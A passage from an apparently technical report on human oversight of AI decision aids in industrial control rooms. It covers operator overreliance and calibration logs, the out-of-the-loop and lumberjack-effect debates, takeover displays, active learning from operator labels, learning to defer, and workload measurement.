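Designers can also have operators give their judgment before seeing the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with several designs that made people think before accepting advice, one of which was asking first. The designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that chooses a screen by asking operators which they prefer could therefore pick the one that leads to more errors. Operators who have committed to a wrong diagnosis may also defend it. When a fault develops slowly enough to allow it, asking first also provides a record of what the operator thought before seeing the advice.

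### Measuring calibration from logs

A plant can measure calibration by comparing how often operators accept advice when it is right with how often they accept it when it is wrong. Take two fictional operators who each receive 200 recommendations, of which 180 later prove right and 20 wrong:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when right | 171 of 180 (95%) | 153 of 180 (85%) |
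| Accepted when wrong | 17 of 20 (85%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Difference | 10 points | 65 points |
| Accepted overall | 94% | 79% |

Operator A accepts the system's advice about as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Operator B is much better at telling right advice from wrong but accepts less of it overall, so a report that counted only overall acceptance would make B look resistant to the new system.

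However, B makes fewer correct decisions than A. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right action, A decides correctly in 174 cases and B in 169, while a person who accepted all the advice would be right in 180. B does better only when the harm from each kind of error is counted. Suppose that rejecting right advice does one unit of harm and accepting wrong advice does ten. B's errors then do 67 units of harm and A's do 179, while accepting all the advice does 200. The company needs to know both the acceptance rates and the harm from each kind of error, because a large difference between the rates is not a goal in itself.

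An operator who accepts the system's advice may have reached the same conclusion alone, so acceptance doesn't prove reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators guarding drones against cyberattacks, therefore logs each decision before and after the advice. It then uses two measures to separate warranted from blind reliance. The first is how often the operator switched after being wrong at first when the AI was right. The second is how often the operator kept a correct initial decision when the AI was wrong. An operator who switches in 30 of 40 cases where the AI is right, but holds firm in only 4 of 10 where it is wrong, is giving up correct judgments too easily.

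These logs have several weaknesses. Wrong advice is rare in a good system, so the most important figure rests on few cases. Operator B's 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 6% to 44%. As with predictive alarms, once the operator has acted on advice, it is hard to judge whether the advice was right. Acceptance rates also don't measure delay. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the students with false alarms agreed with nearly every true alarm but took four times as long to do so.

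For warnings, the log should include the response time and which readings the operator opened before acting. For periods without warnings, it should include any dangers the model missed and how often the operator looked at the underlying data. An operator who accepts 50 diagnoses in a row without opening a trend panel may be complacent even if all 50 were right.

### What operators say they want

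Bach and colleagues found that researchers in safety-critical industries most often measure how people work with AI by asking users about their perceptions, trust and attitudes. Questionnaires are cheap and can record users' reasons, which logs cannot, but they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. They can also be insensitive to differences in design. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compared three kinds of AI support and found no significant difference in participants' overall trust ratings (p = 0.187), which leaves open whether participants used the advice differently.

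*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of ships' officers with 66 complete responses, collected between December 2025 and April 2026. About half came from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at images of two possible collisions, said what they would do, and then saw a simulated assistant's advice. Their trust in the assistant was moderate. They were typically neutral about positive statements about it and mildly disagreed with negative ones.

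Trust scores were almost the same for a simple encounter and for an ambiguous one in dense traffic, and the officers said they had rarely changed their decision after seeing the advice. These results are weak evidence about calibration because the assistant was never wrong and the officers' own answers mostly matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to lower their trust or change their minds.

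In their written answers, officers said they wanted help building a picture of the situation, more confidence for junior colleagues, and time to consider factors outside the assistant's data. They worried about faulty sensors, jammed or falsified satellite positions, and sequences of encounters too complex for the assistant. They also feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves.

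Plant operators may have different concerns, but a company can ask them the same open questions before it installs a model. If they mention a flow meter that sticks in cold weather, engineers can find the hours when it stuck and check the logs to see whether operators accepted less of the model's advice then.

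## Keeping operators able to take over

An operator who rightly rejects a system's advice has to run that part of the plant without it. People often do this badly after hours of only supervising, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In slides for NASA, the psychologist Christopher Wickens explains that the operator may not notice that something is wrong, may not understand what is wrong, or may have lost the skill to correct it.

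### How supervision weakens readiness

Vigilance falls during quiet monitoring. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review that found a decline within 5 to 15 minutes in jobs such as air traffic control, nuclear work and lifeguarding. However, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the decline in vigilance but only four in real workplaces. Two of those four concerned radar operators. One reported a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but gave few details of its methods, and the other found no decline among 16 operators.

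Laboratory figures may overstate how much control room operators' vigilance declines, because operators also take calls, talk to field workers and answer alarms. Falling vigilance is most dangerous when a slow change sets off no alarm. Signs of it include trend panels that nobody opens for hours and drifts that are first noticed by the next shift.

The operator's knowledge of the plant's state can also become outdated. Suppose the fictional reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog overnight. The control system holds the temperature at 180 degrees by opening the cooling valve from 40% to 85%, so the temperature trend stays flat. If the controller then fails, an operator who remembers the valve at 40% will expect plenty of spare cooling, but three-quarters of it is gone. Wickens adds that people understand a system's state less well when they no longer choose the actions themselves. The aid at the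 formaldehyde plant may have lowered awareness in this way.

Manual skill fades too, as Bainbridge argued. An operator who is out of practice may delay switching to manual control or look up steps that used to be routine.

The simulator or plant log often shows why a takeover was slow. An operator who opens six screens before touching anything probably has an out-of-date understanding of the plant's state. One who chooses the right valve at once but then makes the temperature oscillate needs practice at manual control. One who chooses the right valve and keeps the temperature steady, but starts ten minutes late, was probably slow to notice the problem.

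### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers have proposed that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

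The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which without ties is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of conditions that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. If results worsen at each step up through three degrees of automation, all three pairs appear in opposite orders and τ is −1.

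| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported (p < 0.001). The losses of manual performance and awareness are less certain. Both were significant in the team's one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither would be significant under the more common two-sided test (p ≈ 0.06 for manual performance and p ≈ 0.10 for awareness).

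Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. In an experiment with only two conditions, a significant delay of half a second gives the same tau of −1 as a delay of ten minutes.

The meta-analysis is often cited for the more specific finding that automation seemed to do the most harm when it went beyond analysing the situation and began to choose the action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured manual performance after a breakdown, with an average τ of −0.90. The finding is therefore a reasonable hypothesis but a weak basis for a design rule.

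Even a real trade-off would not prove that less automation is safer. Suppose that operators mishandle 5% of upsets without an aid, 2% with a working aid and 40% when the aid fails. If the aid fails in a share q of upsets, it reduces the total number of mishandled upsets as long as

0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q < 0.05

This holds when q is below about 8%. A company would also have to consider whether the aid fails in the most dangerous upsets.

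### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the results therefore provide little evidence about complex workplaces. The other four experiments found no significant loss of awareness or manual performance when they measured them, but some were very small, including one with only six participants.

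In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the claim with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant control room. The data came from a 2002 experiment designed for another purpose. Eight crews used four versions of a computerised procedure system, ranging from manual to highly automated.

Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which control the relief valves, and one relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. Another disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced it again.

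Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the versions, and situation awareness rose with more automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, also reports that operators rated their cooperation with the automation differently across the versions (p = 0.01). They felt more out of the loop with higher automation, although their measured performance was no worse.

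Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not test the claim properly. The procedure system kept working when the relief valve failed. A working aid could well help a crew manage a plant fault, but that would not show how the crew copes without the aid. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the aid's benefits with its drawbacks.

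The measure of operators' awareness was another weakness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also think the operators' own reports deserved more weight.

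Finally, eight crews are too few to rule out an important effect. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is well over one standard deviation. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with data from two more scenarios, which again showed no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). These results make a large effect less likely, but they do not address the objection about which system failed.

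Other studies with experts leave the same gap. An earlier nuclear experiment did measure routine work, and found that automated procedures made it more efficient but had no measured effect on performance after a failure. Participants worked alone and did not have to use the aid, and the slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had expert rail signallers work with three levels of automation. Workload fell as automation increased, even when train services were disrupted, and performance varied least at the highest level. But the disruptions the automation had to handle did not involve a failure of the automation itself, and the experiment did not measure awareness.

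### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute moved to definitions in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They used three aviation events to show what a narrow definition leaves out. One of their categories is a breakdown inside the automation, such as a programming error. Another is systemic failure, in which working software acts on a false sensor reading or meets conditions it wasn't designed for. In a third, the design misleads the operator, for example by hiding a change of mode.

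On this view, the stuck relief valve was a fair test, because it stopped the procedure system from continuing. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, similarly hold that what matters to operators is the loss of the automation's function, whatever the cause. Slides from the National Academies list a stuck hydraulic valve among automation failures. One critic who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues also accepted the stuck relief valve as a realistic failure.

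Whether the crew could see the failure matters more than what it is called. When a procedure system stops, the crew has a reason to look for a fault. If it keeps running but recommends the wrong step, it looks normal, and a crew that has stopped checking it may follow the recommendation. The nuclear experiment provides some evidence about visible stops but almost none about wrong recommendations, where over-reliance is most likely to have an effect.

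The exchange did not settle the dispute. Critics pointed to aviation accidents in which experienced pilots lost track of what the automation was doing. These accidents prove that experts can fall out of the loop, but accident reports leave out successful takeovers, so they cannot show whether the risk rises with the degree of automation.

A better experiment would use licensed crews and two versions of the same aid. One version would only diagnose faults, and the other would also choose and carry out the response. Each crew would use one version through several ordinary upsets, so that researchers could measure routine performance. Researchers would then ask the crew for current facts about the plant, such as whether a certain valve was open. Immediately afterwards, the aid would show a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

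Only the first failure should count, because crews expect trouble after it. Each crew therefore provides one result, and detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 26 crews for each version, or 52 in all. Several companies would probably have to cooperate. If the two groups recovered equally well, a large lumberjack effect would be unlikely for licensed crews. If the crews with the more automated version did better in routine work but clearly worse after the failure, Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts would be hard to maintain.

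### Manual operation and simulator practice

Without waiting for that experiment, a company can protect its operators' skills by scheduling periods in which they run part of the plant by hand. The meta-analysis supports this only indirectly, because it did not test practice as a remedy. If choosing the action is what keeps people ready, operators should decide what to do during these periods as well as move the valves, since typing in settings that the software recommends gives them little practice at deciding.

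Practicing manual control can cause additional upsets. Suppose 20 operators each control the reactor by hand for one hour a month, a total of 240 hours a year. If upsets occur once every 500 hours under manual control and once every 2,000 hours under automatic control, the practice adds about 0.36 upsets a year. The company should schedule this practice when production is steady and the safety instrumented system is fully working, and avoid it for processes that a person cannot control safely.

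Manual operation in calm conditions maintains an operator's feel for the process, but experience of rare failures has to come from a simulator. People often miss an automated system's first failure and detect later ones better, so it makes sense for the first to happen in training. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people on automation failures, so operators with such training might lose less than its results suggest.

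The formula that Bridges and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how often to practise. With 12-hour shifts and otherwise normal conditions, it estimates these probabilities that an operator will fail to respond correctly:

| Practice | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 11% |
| Four times a year | 4.8% |
| Once a month | 2.5% |

These estimates apply to a known response, so practising the answer to a failed pump says little about readiness for a faulty flow meter.

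Repetition alone may not be enough. The nuclear crews met four variants of the same valve failure, yet some never found the right response and others did not apply it consistently. An instructor should therefore go through the crew's reasoning afterward. The same symptom should also have different causes in different scenarios. If low cooling flow always comes from a failed pump in the simulator, operators will learn to assume a failed pump. In some sessions, the fault should come after an hour of uneventful supervision, because a crew that expects a fault in the first five minutes gets no practice at catching up on what the system is doing.

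### Handing over control

A handover display should correct the operator's outdated understanding of the plant. For the reactor with clogged cooling pipes, it could read "Temperature controller failed. Cooling valve at 85%, up from 40% at midnight. About nine minutes to the shutdown limit." The operator would then know that opening the valve further will help only a little, and that cutting the feed is the better choice. The message "Automatic control failed" would be accurate but would leave out the most important fact, which is how far the valve has already opened.

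The display should also show which functions the operator now controls. If the controller fails but the software still adjusts the feed, the operator and the software may work against each other. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), an analysis of aircraft autopilots, argues that designers' main task is to convey the automation's state and behaviour, including when it works as designed but still leads to danger. For a plant, that means showing the automation's goal and how close it is to its limits before control passes to the operator. A warning when the cooling valve passed 70% would have let the operator investigate without a handover.

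Sharpe and colleagues suggest bringing people back into control gradually, with AI summaries of the situation or prompts that direct their attention. They know of no such method that has been validated by experiment and is also used in the safety-critical fields they discuss. A company should therefore test its own design. In a simulator, it can give half the crews the new display, stop the automation without notice, and measure how long crews take to take the first correct action and how often they have to reverse an action.

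If a language model writes the summary, the values and times in it should come directly from the plant's records, because an operator who has just lost track of what the plant is doing is less able to notice an error.

### Holding the plant while the operator catches up

Some takeovers will be slow no matter how good the display is. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites research on highly automated inland vessels suggesting that takeovers need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. On conventional merchant ships, survey results suggest that regaining awareness and responding can take minutes, including the walk to the controls.

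One system for autonomous boats gives the operator more time to take over. When the boat meets something unusual, such as a fire or a diver's flag, the system alerts a remote operator. While the operator responds, an AI model that interprets images either keeps the boat where it is or chooses a cautious manoeuvre from a short list of paths that other software has checked for open water. The model can't change the overall voyage plan, and the operator can override it immediately with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the slower models' understanding of the scene. In scenes with a fire, the system kept the boat further away than simpler rules did. The whole sequence worked in a trial on the water, but these results concern the choice of manoeuvre and do not show that operators take over better.

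A plant could use the same principle with a simpler fixed response, such as reducing the feed. On the 12-minute reactor, a response that includes ten minutes of diagnosis takes 18 minutes. Suppose software reduces the feed as soon as the pump stops, and by the third minute this has halved the rate of heating. The remaining nine minutes become 18, so the vessel would burst after 21 minutes instead of 12. The operator could then finish with three minutes to spare, which is still too small a margin to rely on.

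The holding action must still work after the failure that makes it necessary. A crashed control system cannot reduce the feed, so that function may need separate equipment. The system must also have a safe state to hold. A boat can often wait in place, but some reactions keep releasing heat after the feed stops, so the plant may have to go straight to emergency cooling or shutdown.

The extra time is limited, so the safety instrumented system should shut the plant down if the operator has not taken control by a set deadline, or if the temperature reaches its limit first. The screen should show both the holding action and the time left, or the operator may mistake a slower rise in temperature for a recovery.

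## Asking the operator when the model is unsure

In a takeover, the operator runs part of the plant without the automation. Software can also keep running and ask a person for a single judgment, for example when a model gives two safety levels nearly the same probability. It may request a label, the correct safety level for one data sample, so that the model can learn from it. Or it may hand over the decision, so that the person's answer determines what happens next. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between people who supply training data and people who carry out tasks that are hard for computers.

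A request for a label can wait an hour, but a request for a decision needs a timely answer from someone who can act on the plant. If a screen mixes the two, the operator has to guess which requests are urgent.

### Why a trained model still needs people

Suppose the fictional reactor gets a new catalyst, and the reaction now runs out of control at 190 degrees instead of 200. A reading of 185 looks the same as it did last month, but the margin has shrunk from 15 degrees to 5. This is concept drift, and software that watches only the readings cannot detect it. The joint distribution of the measurements M and the safety state S has two parts:

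P(M, S) = P(M) × P(S | M)

He et al. call an environment non-stationary when this joint distribution differs between two periods. A change in P(M), such as one caused by a run of cold days, can be detected from the sensor data alone. Detecting a change in P(S | M), or what the readings mean for safety, also requires knowing the true safety state for some of the readings, either because someone labels them or because an accident reveals it.

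Unsafe states are also rare. If a plant is unsafe for 10 minutes a year and is sampled once a second, a person who labels a random 1% of the samples has to label about 315,000 a year. Only about six of those come from an unsafe state, and they may all come from the same incident.

### From a prediction to an update

Online active learning chooses which samples a person should label while the data are still arriving. For each new sample, the model first predicts a probability for every safety level. The software then scores how uncertain the prediction is. A common score is

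u = 1 − max p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of level k. If the reactor model gives "high" 45%, "medium" 48% and "low" 7%, the score is 0.52. Next, the software decides whether to ask. It does so only if

u > τ and n < b × t

where τ is a threshold, n is the number of questions asked so far, t is the number of samples so far, and b is the budget, the share of samples that people have agreed to label. Two hours into a shift, with one sample a second and a budget of 1%, the allowance is 72 questions. If the software has asked 65 and the threshold is 0.4, it asks about this sample. An expert answers "medium", and the software adjusts the model's settings to make "medium" more probable for similar readings.

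A fixed threshold tends to use up the allowance of questions early on a difficult day, so many versions raise the threshold after each question and lower it slowly in between. Liu and colleagues describe two other options for data that arrive in chunks. The software can discard a whole chunk from which the model would learn little, or ask about a fixed proportion of the most valuable samples in each chunk.

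The uncertainty score misses errors that the model makes with confidence. After the catalyst change, for example, the model may give a reading of 185 degrees a 99% probability of "high safety", so the rule never selects it for the operator to label. The remedy is to use part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, on samples chosen at random. Unlike labels for samples chosen by uncertainty, the labels for these samples also give an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. *Active learning for data streams*, a 2023 survey, points out that companies use these methods because labels are scarce, and that the same scarcity makes it hard to check whether a method is working.

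New models also have a cold-start problem. With only a handful of training labels, their uncertainty scores are poor, so they select poor questions. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) cites work suggesting that it is better to choose samples that resemble the existing data when only a few can be labelled, and hard samples when many can. A plant could therefore start by asking operators about ordinary running and move on to borderline cases later.

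### The Jiaolong studies

Zeyi Liu, Xiao He and colleagues at Tsinghua University have tested several such methods on data from Jiaolong, a Chinese crewed submersible. The data contain concept drift because the criteria for a safe state change with depth. One of the group's methods works with limited memory and few labels on data from the life-support system. Another handles rare safety levels by choosing samples that add information to those already chosen, since a second question about nearly the same moment teaches the model little. In 2024 He and Liu published a method for data that arrive in chunks. It interprets the model's behaviour as it changes and uses this to guide the questions. *Awesome-OL* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects several of these query strategies in an open toolkit, so other researchers can compare them on their own data.

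The group's PB-OEL method shows how accuracy depends on the supply of labels. Hu and colleagues used records from a single dive in March 2017, with 24 sensors and three safety levels. Ten small models vote on the level, and a model's vote gains weight when it has favoured the correct one. The models started with only one labelled sample for each level. If the expert rejects a prediction without naming the correct level, each model lowers its score for the rejected level and leaves its other scores unchanged. A drift detector triggers retraining on recent samples when the models' confidence in the correct level falls.

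| Samples with a full label | PB-OEL accuracy | Best of six established methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 73.3% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 60% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

The method clearly helps when full labels are scarce, but the result in the top row relied on feedback for every sample. Each sample without a full label still received a verdict of right or wrong, and confirming a prediction reveals the correct level. Because 95.7% of predictions were correct, the model learned the true level of nearly every sample. At one sample a second, an expert would have to give 28,800 verdicts in an eight-hour shift, which would take 16 hours even at two seconds each. A plant would still need a query rule to reduce the number of questions.

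No expert took part in the experiment. The software used the recorded labels as feedback, which was immediate and always treated as correct. It also gave full labels to random samples rather than mainly to clear cases, which probably teach the model less. The accuracy figures combine all three levels, so they do not show how often the model missed a dangerous state.

All the methods in the comparison also picked a safety level at random in 0.5% of cases to gather information. That would put about 144 random readings a shift on a control room screen. A plant should keep these random readings in the labelling queue and show the operator only the most probable level.

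Choosing which cases to ask about may improve accuracy only slightly over asking at random. In *Active Domain Adaptation for Safety Assessment*, Liu, He and Wang (2024) used data from a test rig for motor bearings, where larger defects counted as less safe. They trained a model at one motor load and moved it to another, where the data included a type of fault missing from its training. With randomly chosen labels, average accuracy was 74.5%, 82.8% or 78.1%, depending on the missing fault. The best selective versions reached 76.1%, 83.7% and 79.4%, but they were picked from six variants after the results were known. The gain could be larger in a working plant, where random questions would almost never land on an unsafe state. The rig's data included many severe defects, so random questions found them easily. Here too, the labels came from the data set, not from an operator.

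### How much work the questions make

At one sample a second, an eight-hour shift produces 28,800 samples, so a budget of questions on 1% of samples allows 288 questions. If each takes the operator 20 seconds to answer, together they take 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. Answering questions can therefore become the operator's largest single task, even when the budget seems small to the engineer who sets it.

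The questions also come in bursts, because a model tends to be uncertain when the plant is behaving unusually. Some methods deliberately increase this effect. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) proposes raising the budget after the software detects drift, so that the model adapts sooner, and cutting it afterward to keep the same average. If the budget rose from 1% to 5% for 20 minutes, the operator would get 60 questions. Answering them would take the full 20 minutes, leaving no time for other work just when the plant has changed. To make up for the 48 extra questions, the budget would then have to stay at 0.5% for two hours and 40 minutes.

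Most label questions should therefore go to someone other than the operator on duty, or wait until the plant is calm. The software can still choose the samples as they arrive and save them, with the surrounding trends, for an engineer to label in a batch. The software would have to estimate separately whether the operator has time for a question at a given moment.

Grouping uncertain samples into episodes also saves time. If the 288 samples belong to 24 episodes, an engineer can label each episode once. At a minute per episode, which is enough to examine the trends properly, this takes 24 minutes instead of 96. The engineer should mark when the safety level changed within an episode, because a single label for ten minutes of data may be wrong for half of that time.

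Letting the model label the easy samples also saves work. In *General Hazard Detection* (2026), people label only the weak samples during training, and the model's predictions serve as labels for others. This is risky after the meaning of the readings changes, because the reactor model would label 185 degrees "high safety" with great confidence, then train on that label and become even more confident.

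### When the expert is wrong

Suppose experts label 10,000 randomly chosen samples, 1% of which are unsafe, and mislabel 5% of both the safe and the unsafe ones. They correctly label 95 of the 100 unsafe samples, but they also label 495 of the 9,900 safe samples "unsafe", so 84% of the 590 "unsafe" labels are wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms, but here the model is trained on the errors.

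Selective questions change the balance, because uncertain samples are more often unsafe. But they are also harder to judge, so the expert's error rate may rise with them:

| | Random questions | Selective questions | Selective questions, harder to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that are unsafe | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Expert's error rate | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| "Unsafe" labels that are wrong | 84% | 11% | 37% |
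| "Safe" labels that are wrong | 0.05% | 2% | 10% |

When the software asks the operator only about selected samples, an "unsafe" label becomes far more trustworthy and a "safe" label less so. A wrong "safe" label is harmful because it trains the model not to raise an alarm in a dangerous state. A model trained on these labels will also greatly overestimate how common danger is, unless engineers weight each sample to correct for how likely the software was to select it.

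A second opinion adds little work if the software requests it only for "unsafe" labels. For the 10,000 random samples, that means 590 more questions, or 6%. If the second expert also has a 5% error rate and errs independently of the first, about 25 false "unsafe" labels and 90 true ones remain, so the share that are wrong falls from 84% to 22%. But two people who look at the same misleading trend tend to make the same mistake. If the second expert repeats half of the first one's false "unsafe" labels, 73% of the remaining labels are still wrong. The second person should therefore have different evidence, such as a field worker's report. When the two disagree, the sample should go to a third person or stay out of the training data, because recording it as safe would mislabel about five unsafe samples.

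Engineers can also make the update itself tolerate errors. Let p be the probability of danger before the answer arrives and e the expert's error rate. After an "unsafe" label, the probability becomes

(1 − e) × p / ((1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p))

When the operator's error rate e is 5%, an "unsafe" label raises the model's estimate that a sample is unsafe from 1% to only 16%, or from 40% to 93%. The software can train the model toward these updated probabilities instead of treating every "unsafe" label as certain.

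Concept drift looks much like an expert's mistake. After the catalyst change, an engineer who correctly labels 185 degrees "unsafe" contradicts a confident model, so the formula discounts the label. One surprising label should therefore lead to a second opinion, and several similar ones should count as evidence that the model is out of date. Liu and colleagues suggest that software should flag suspected labelling errors and ask experts for further judgments, but they leave the method to future research. Hu and colleagues do the same for noisy labels.

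A plant can measure its operators' error rate by including samples whose answers it already knows among the questions it asks them. If these make up 5% of 288 daily questions, the plant collects 288 test answers in 20 days. That is enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, but not to compare individual operators.

### When the answer comes late

Some labels depend on a laboratory result or an inspection, so they arrive hours after the question. Until then, the model keeps making the same errors and can keep asking nearly the same question. If uncertain samples of one kind appear every 100 seconds and answers take an hour, 36 nearly identical questions will be waiting before the first answer arrives. The query rule should treat a pending question as answered and hold back similar ones.

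The label also has to match the time of the sample. An operator asked at 10:40 about a sample from 10:00 may describe the plant as it is at 10:40. Showing the trend only up to 10:00 prevents this, although for a training label the later data can be useful evidence of what was really happening. The screen should make clear whether the operator should answer from what could have been known at 10:00 or from what turned out to be true.

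A late label may be out of date by the time it arrives. If the plant has since gone back to the old catalyst, a label for the new one will make the model worse for current conditions. Engineers can store each label with its operating conditions and use it when those conditions return. He et al. list delayed labels and human error among unsolved problems.

### Handing over the decision

Learning to defer is a method for deciding which cases the model should keep and which it should pass to a person. Passing on every uncertain case is a poor rule, because the person may do even worse. The better rule, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write it, is to defer when

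P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer and m is the person's answer. The left side is the probability that the person gets this case right, and the right side is the probability that the model's best answer is right. Suppose the model is 90% sure that a pump is healthy, but an operator who can send someone to listen to it would be right 97% of the time. The software should then defer to the operator. If the model is 60% sure and the operator would be right 55% of the time, the software should not defer.

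The software learns from training examples that include both the correct answer and the operator's answer. It therefore needs the operator's answers to cases similar to the one it is assessing, and these are scarce for rare faults. An operator may be right in 92% of all cases but in only 55% of those where the model is unsure, for example because both rely on the same stuck flow meter. Software that used the 92% figure would refer all of those cases to the operator and make more errors. Reliably distinguishing 55% accuracy from 60% takes about 1,500 answers each from the operator and the model, more than most plants will ever collect for one kind of fault.

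The rule can also fail when the operator is busy. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a certain fault and the operator 95%, but during an alarm flood the operator answers in time in only 60% of cases. If the software uses the model's answer when the operator misses the deadline, and the plant can safely wait until then, deferring still gives 89% correct decisions. But if the alarm flood also reduces the operator's accuracy to 65%, deferring gives only 71%, which is worse than the model's 80%, so the software should use the model's answer without asking.

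Mou and colleagues try to account for such changes in a person's accuracy. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their method estimates the person's current accuracy from the time elapsed and from recent answers. They tested it on sorting images, with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, person and model together were 93.7% accurate with the method and 90.4% with a rule that ignored time. For the annotator with the smallest gain, the figures were 94.8% and 93.9%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers from each, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

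Most of the improvement came from the pattern over time that the software had learned in training. Removing all feedback about recent answers made the results at most 0.36 percentage points worse. A learned pattern suits tasks in which people tire at a predictable rate, but alarm floods are unpredictable, so in a plant the software would depend more on feedback, which often arrives late or never. Feedback also covers only the cases that the software passes to the operator. If the software stops deferring to a tired operator, it cannot detect that the operator has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that a company could use the records to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for deferral.

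None of these tests involved an industrial process. In a separate test on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the expert's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. The 2025 and 2026 evidence, including the Jiaolong work, therefore comes from stored labels, simulated experts and replayed answers. It supports the learning methods but does not measure how plant operators respond to being asked.

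The basic deferral rule also counts every error equally. A plant should weigh errors by how serious they are, as it does for warnings, and include actions the software can take when the model is unsure and no operator is free. For example, when the model is 60% sure and the operator would do no better, the software can reduce the reactor's feed first and then ask the operator.

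## Measuring the operator's workload and attention

A model that refers decisions to the operator must account for whether the operator is free to respond, as must any safety estimate that relies on a human response. In the slower reactor, the operator normally fails to respond one time in ten and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, so the chance of an accident once the pump has stopped is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. If an alarm flood makes the operator fail half the time, the chance rises to one in 200, even though the reactor's readings are the same.

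In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) note that performance can fall when workload is too low as well as too high, and that a system can adapt only if it estimates workload in real time. Questionnaires provide that estimate too late. Many tests of situation awareness also require experimenters to pause the task and ask questions (Smith, 2025, *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*), so they can't be used during a real upset.

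### Signals from the body and the control system

An eye tracker records where the operator looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Gaze data can show that an operator looked at the cooling flow, but not whether the operator understood it.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Waves of about four to eight cycles a second at the front of the head grow stronger as a person holds more in mind. Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026) reviewed 37 sources in *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* and found that this signal had the most direct link to mental load. However, body movement disturbs it, and the equipment takes time to set up.

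Heart rate is much easier to record because it only takes a wristband. As mental demand increases, heart rate tends to rise and the time between beats tends to vary less. Exercise, heat and worry have similar effects. Alsanousi and Prabhu found no measure that was both specific to mental load and ready for use in the field.

Laboratory results also transfer poorly to workplaces. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) cites heart rate changes of up to 50% in field studies, compared with at most 10% in laboratories. Walking across the room could push an operator's heart rate past a threshold set in a laboratory.

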